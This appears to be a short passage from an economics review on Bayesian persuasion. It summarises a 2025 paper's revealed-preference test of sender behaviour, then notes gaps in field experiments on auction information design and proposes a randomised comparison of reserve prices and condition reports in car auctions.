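*Revealed Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) calls the non-experimental evidence on persuasion "quite sparse". One obstacle is that researchers seldom know what a real sender wants. To get round this, the paper derives two conditions that hold if and only if some preferences could make a sender's behaviour optimal. Researchers can therefore use data on what receivers believe and do to reject the theory, but not to measure how close a sender came to her best payoff.

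None of the experiments described here tests the more complex solutions, such as ironing, signals with two overlapping messages, or the joint design of an auction and its information. The field experiments also don't compare incentives with information in the same market, so their revenue gains can't show which of the two raises revenue more. An auction house could compare the two by randomly assigning cars to four groups: the usual sale, a calculated reserve price, full condition reports, and reports that give all the best cars the same grade.
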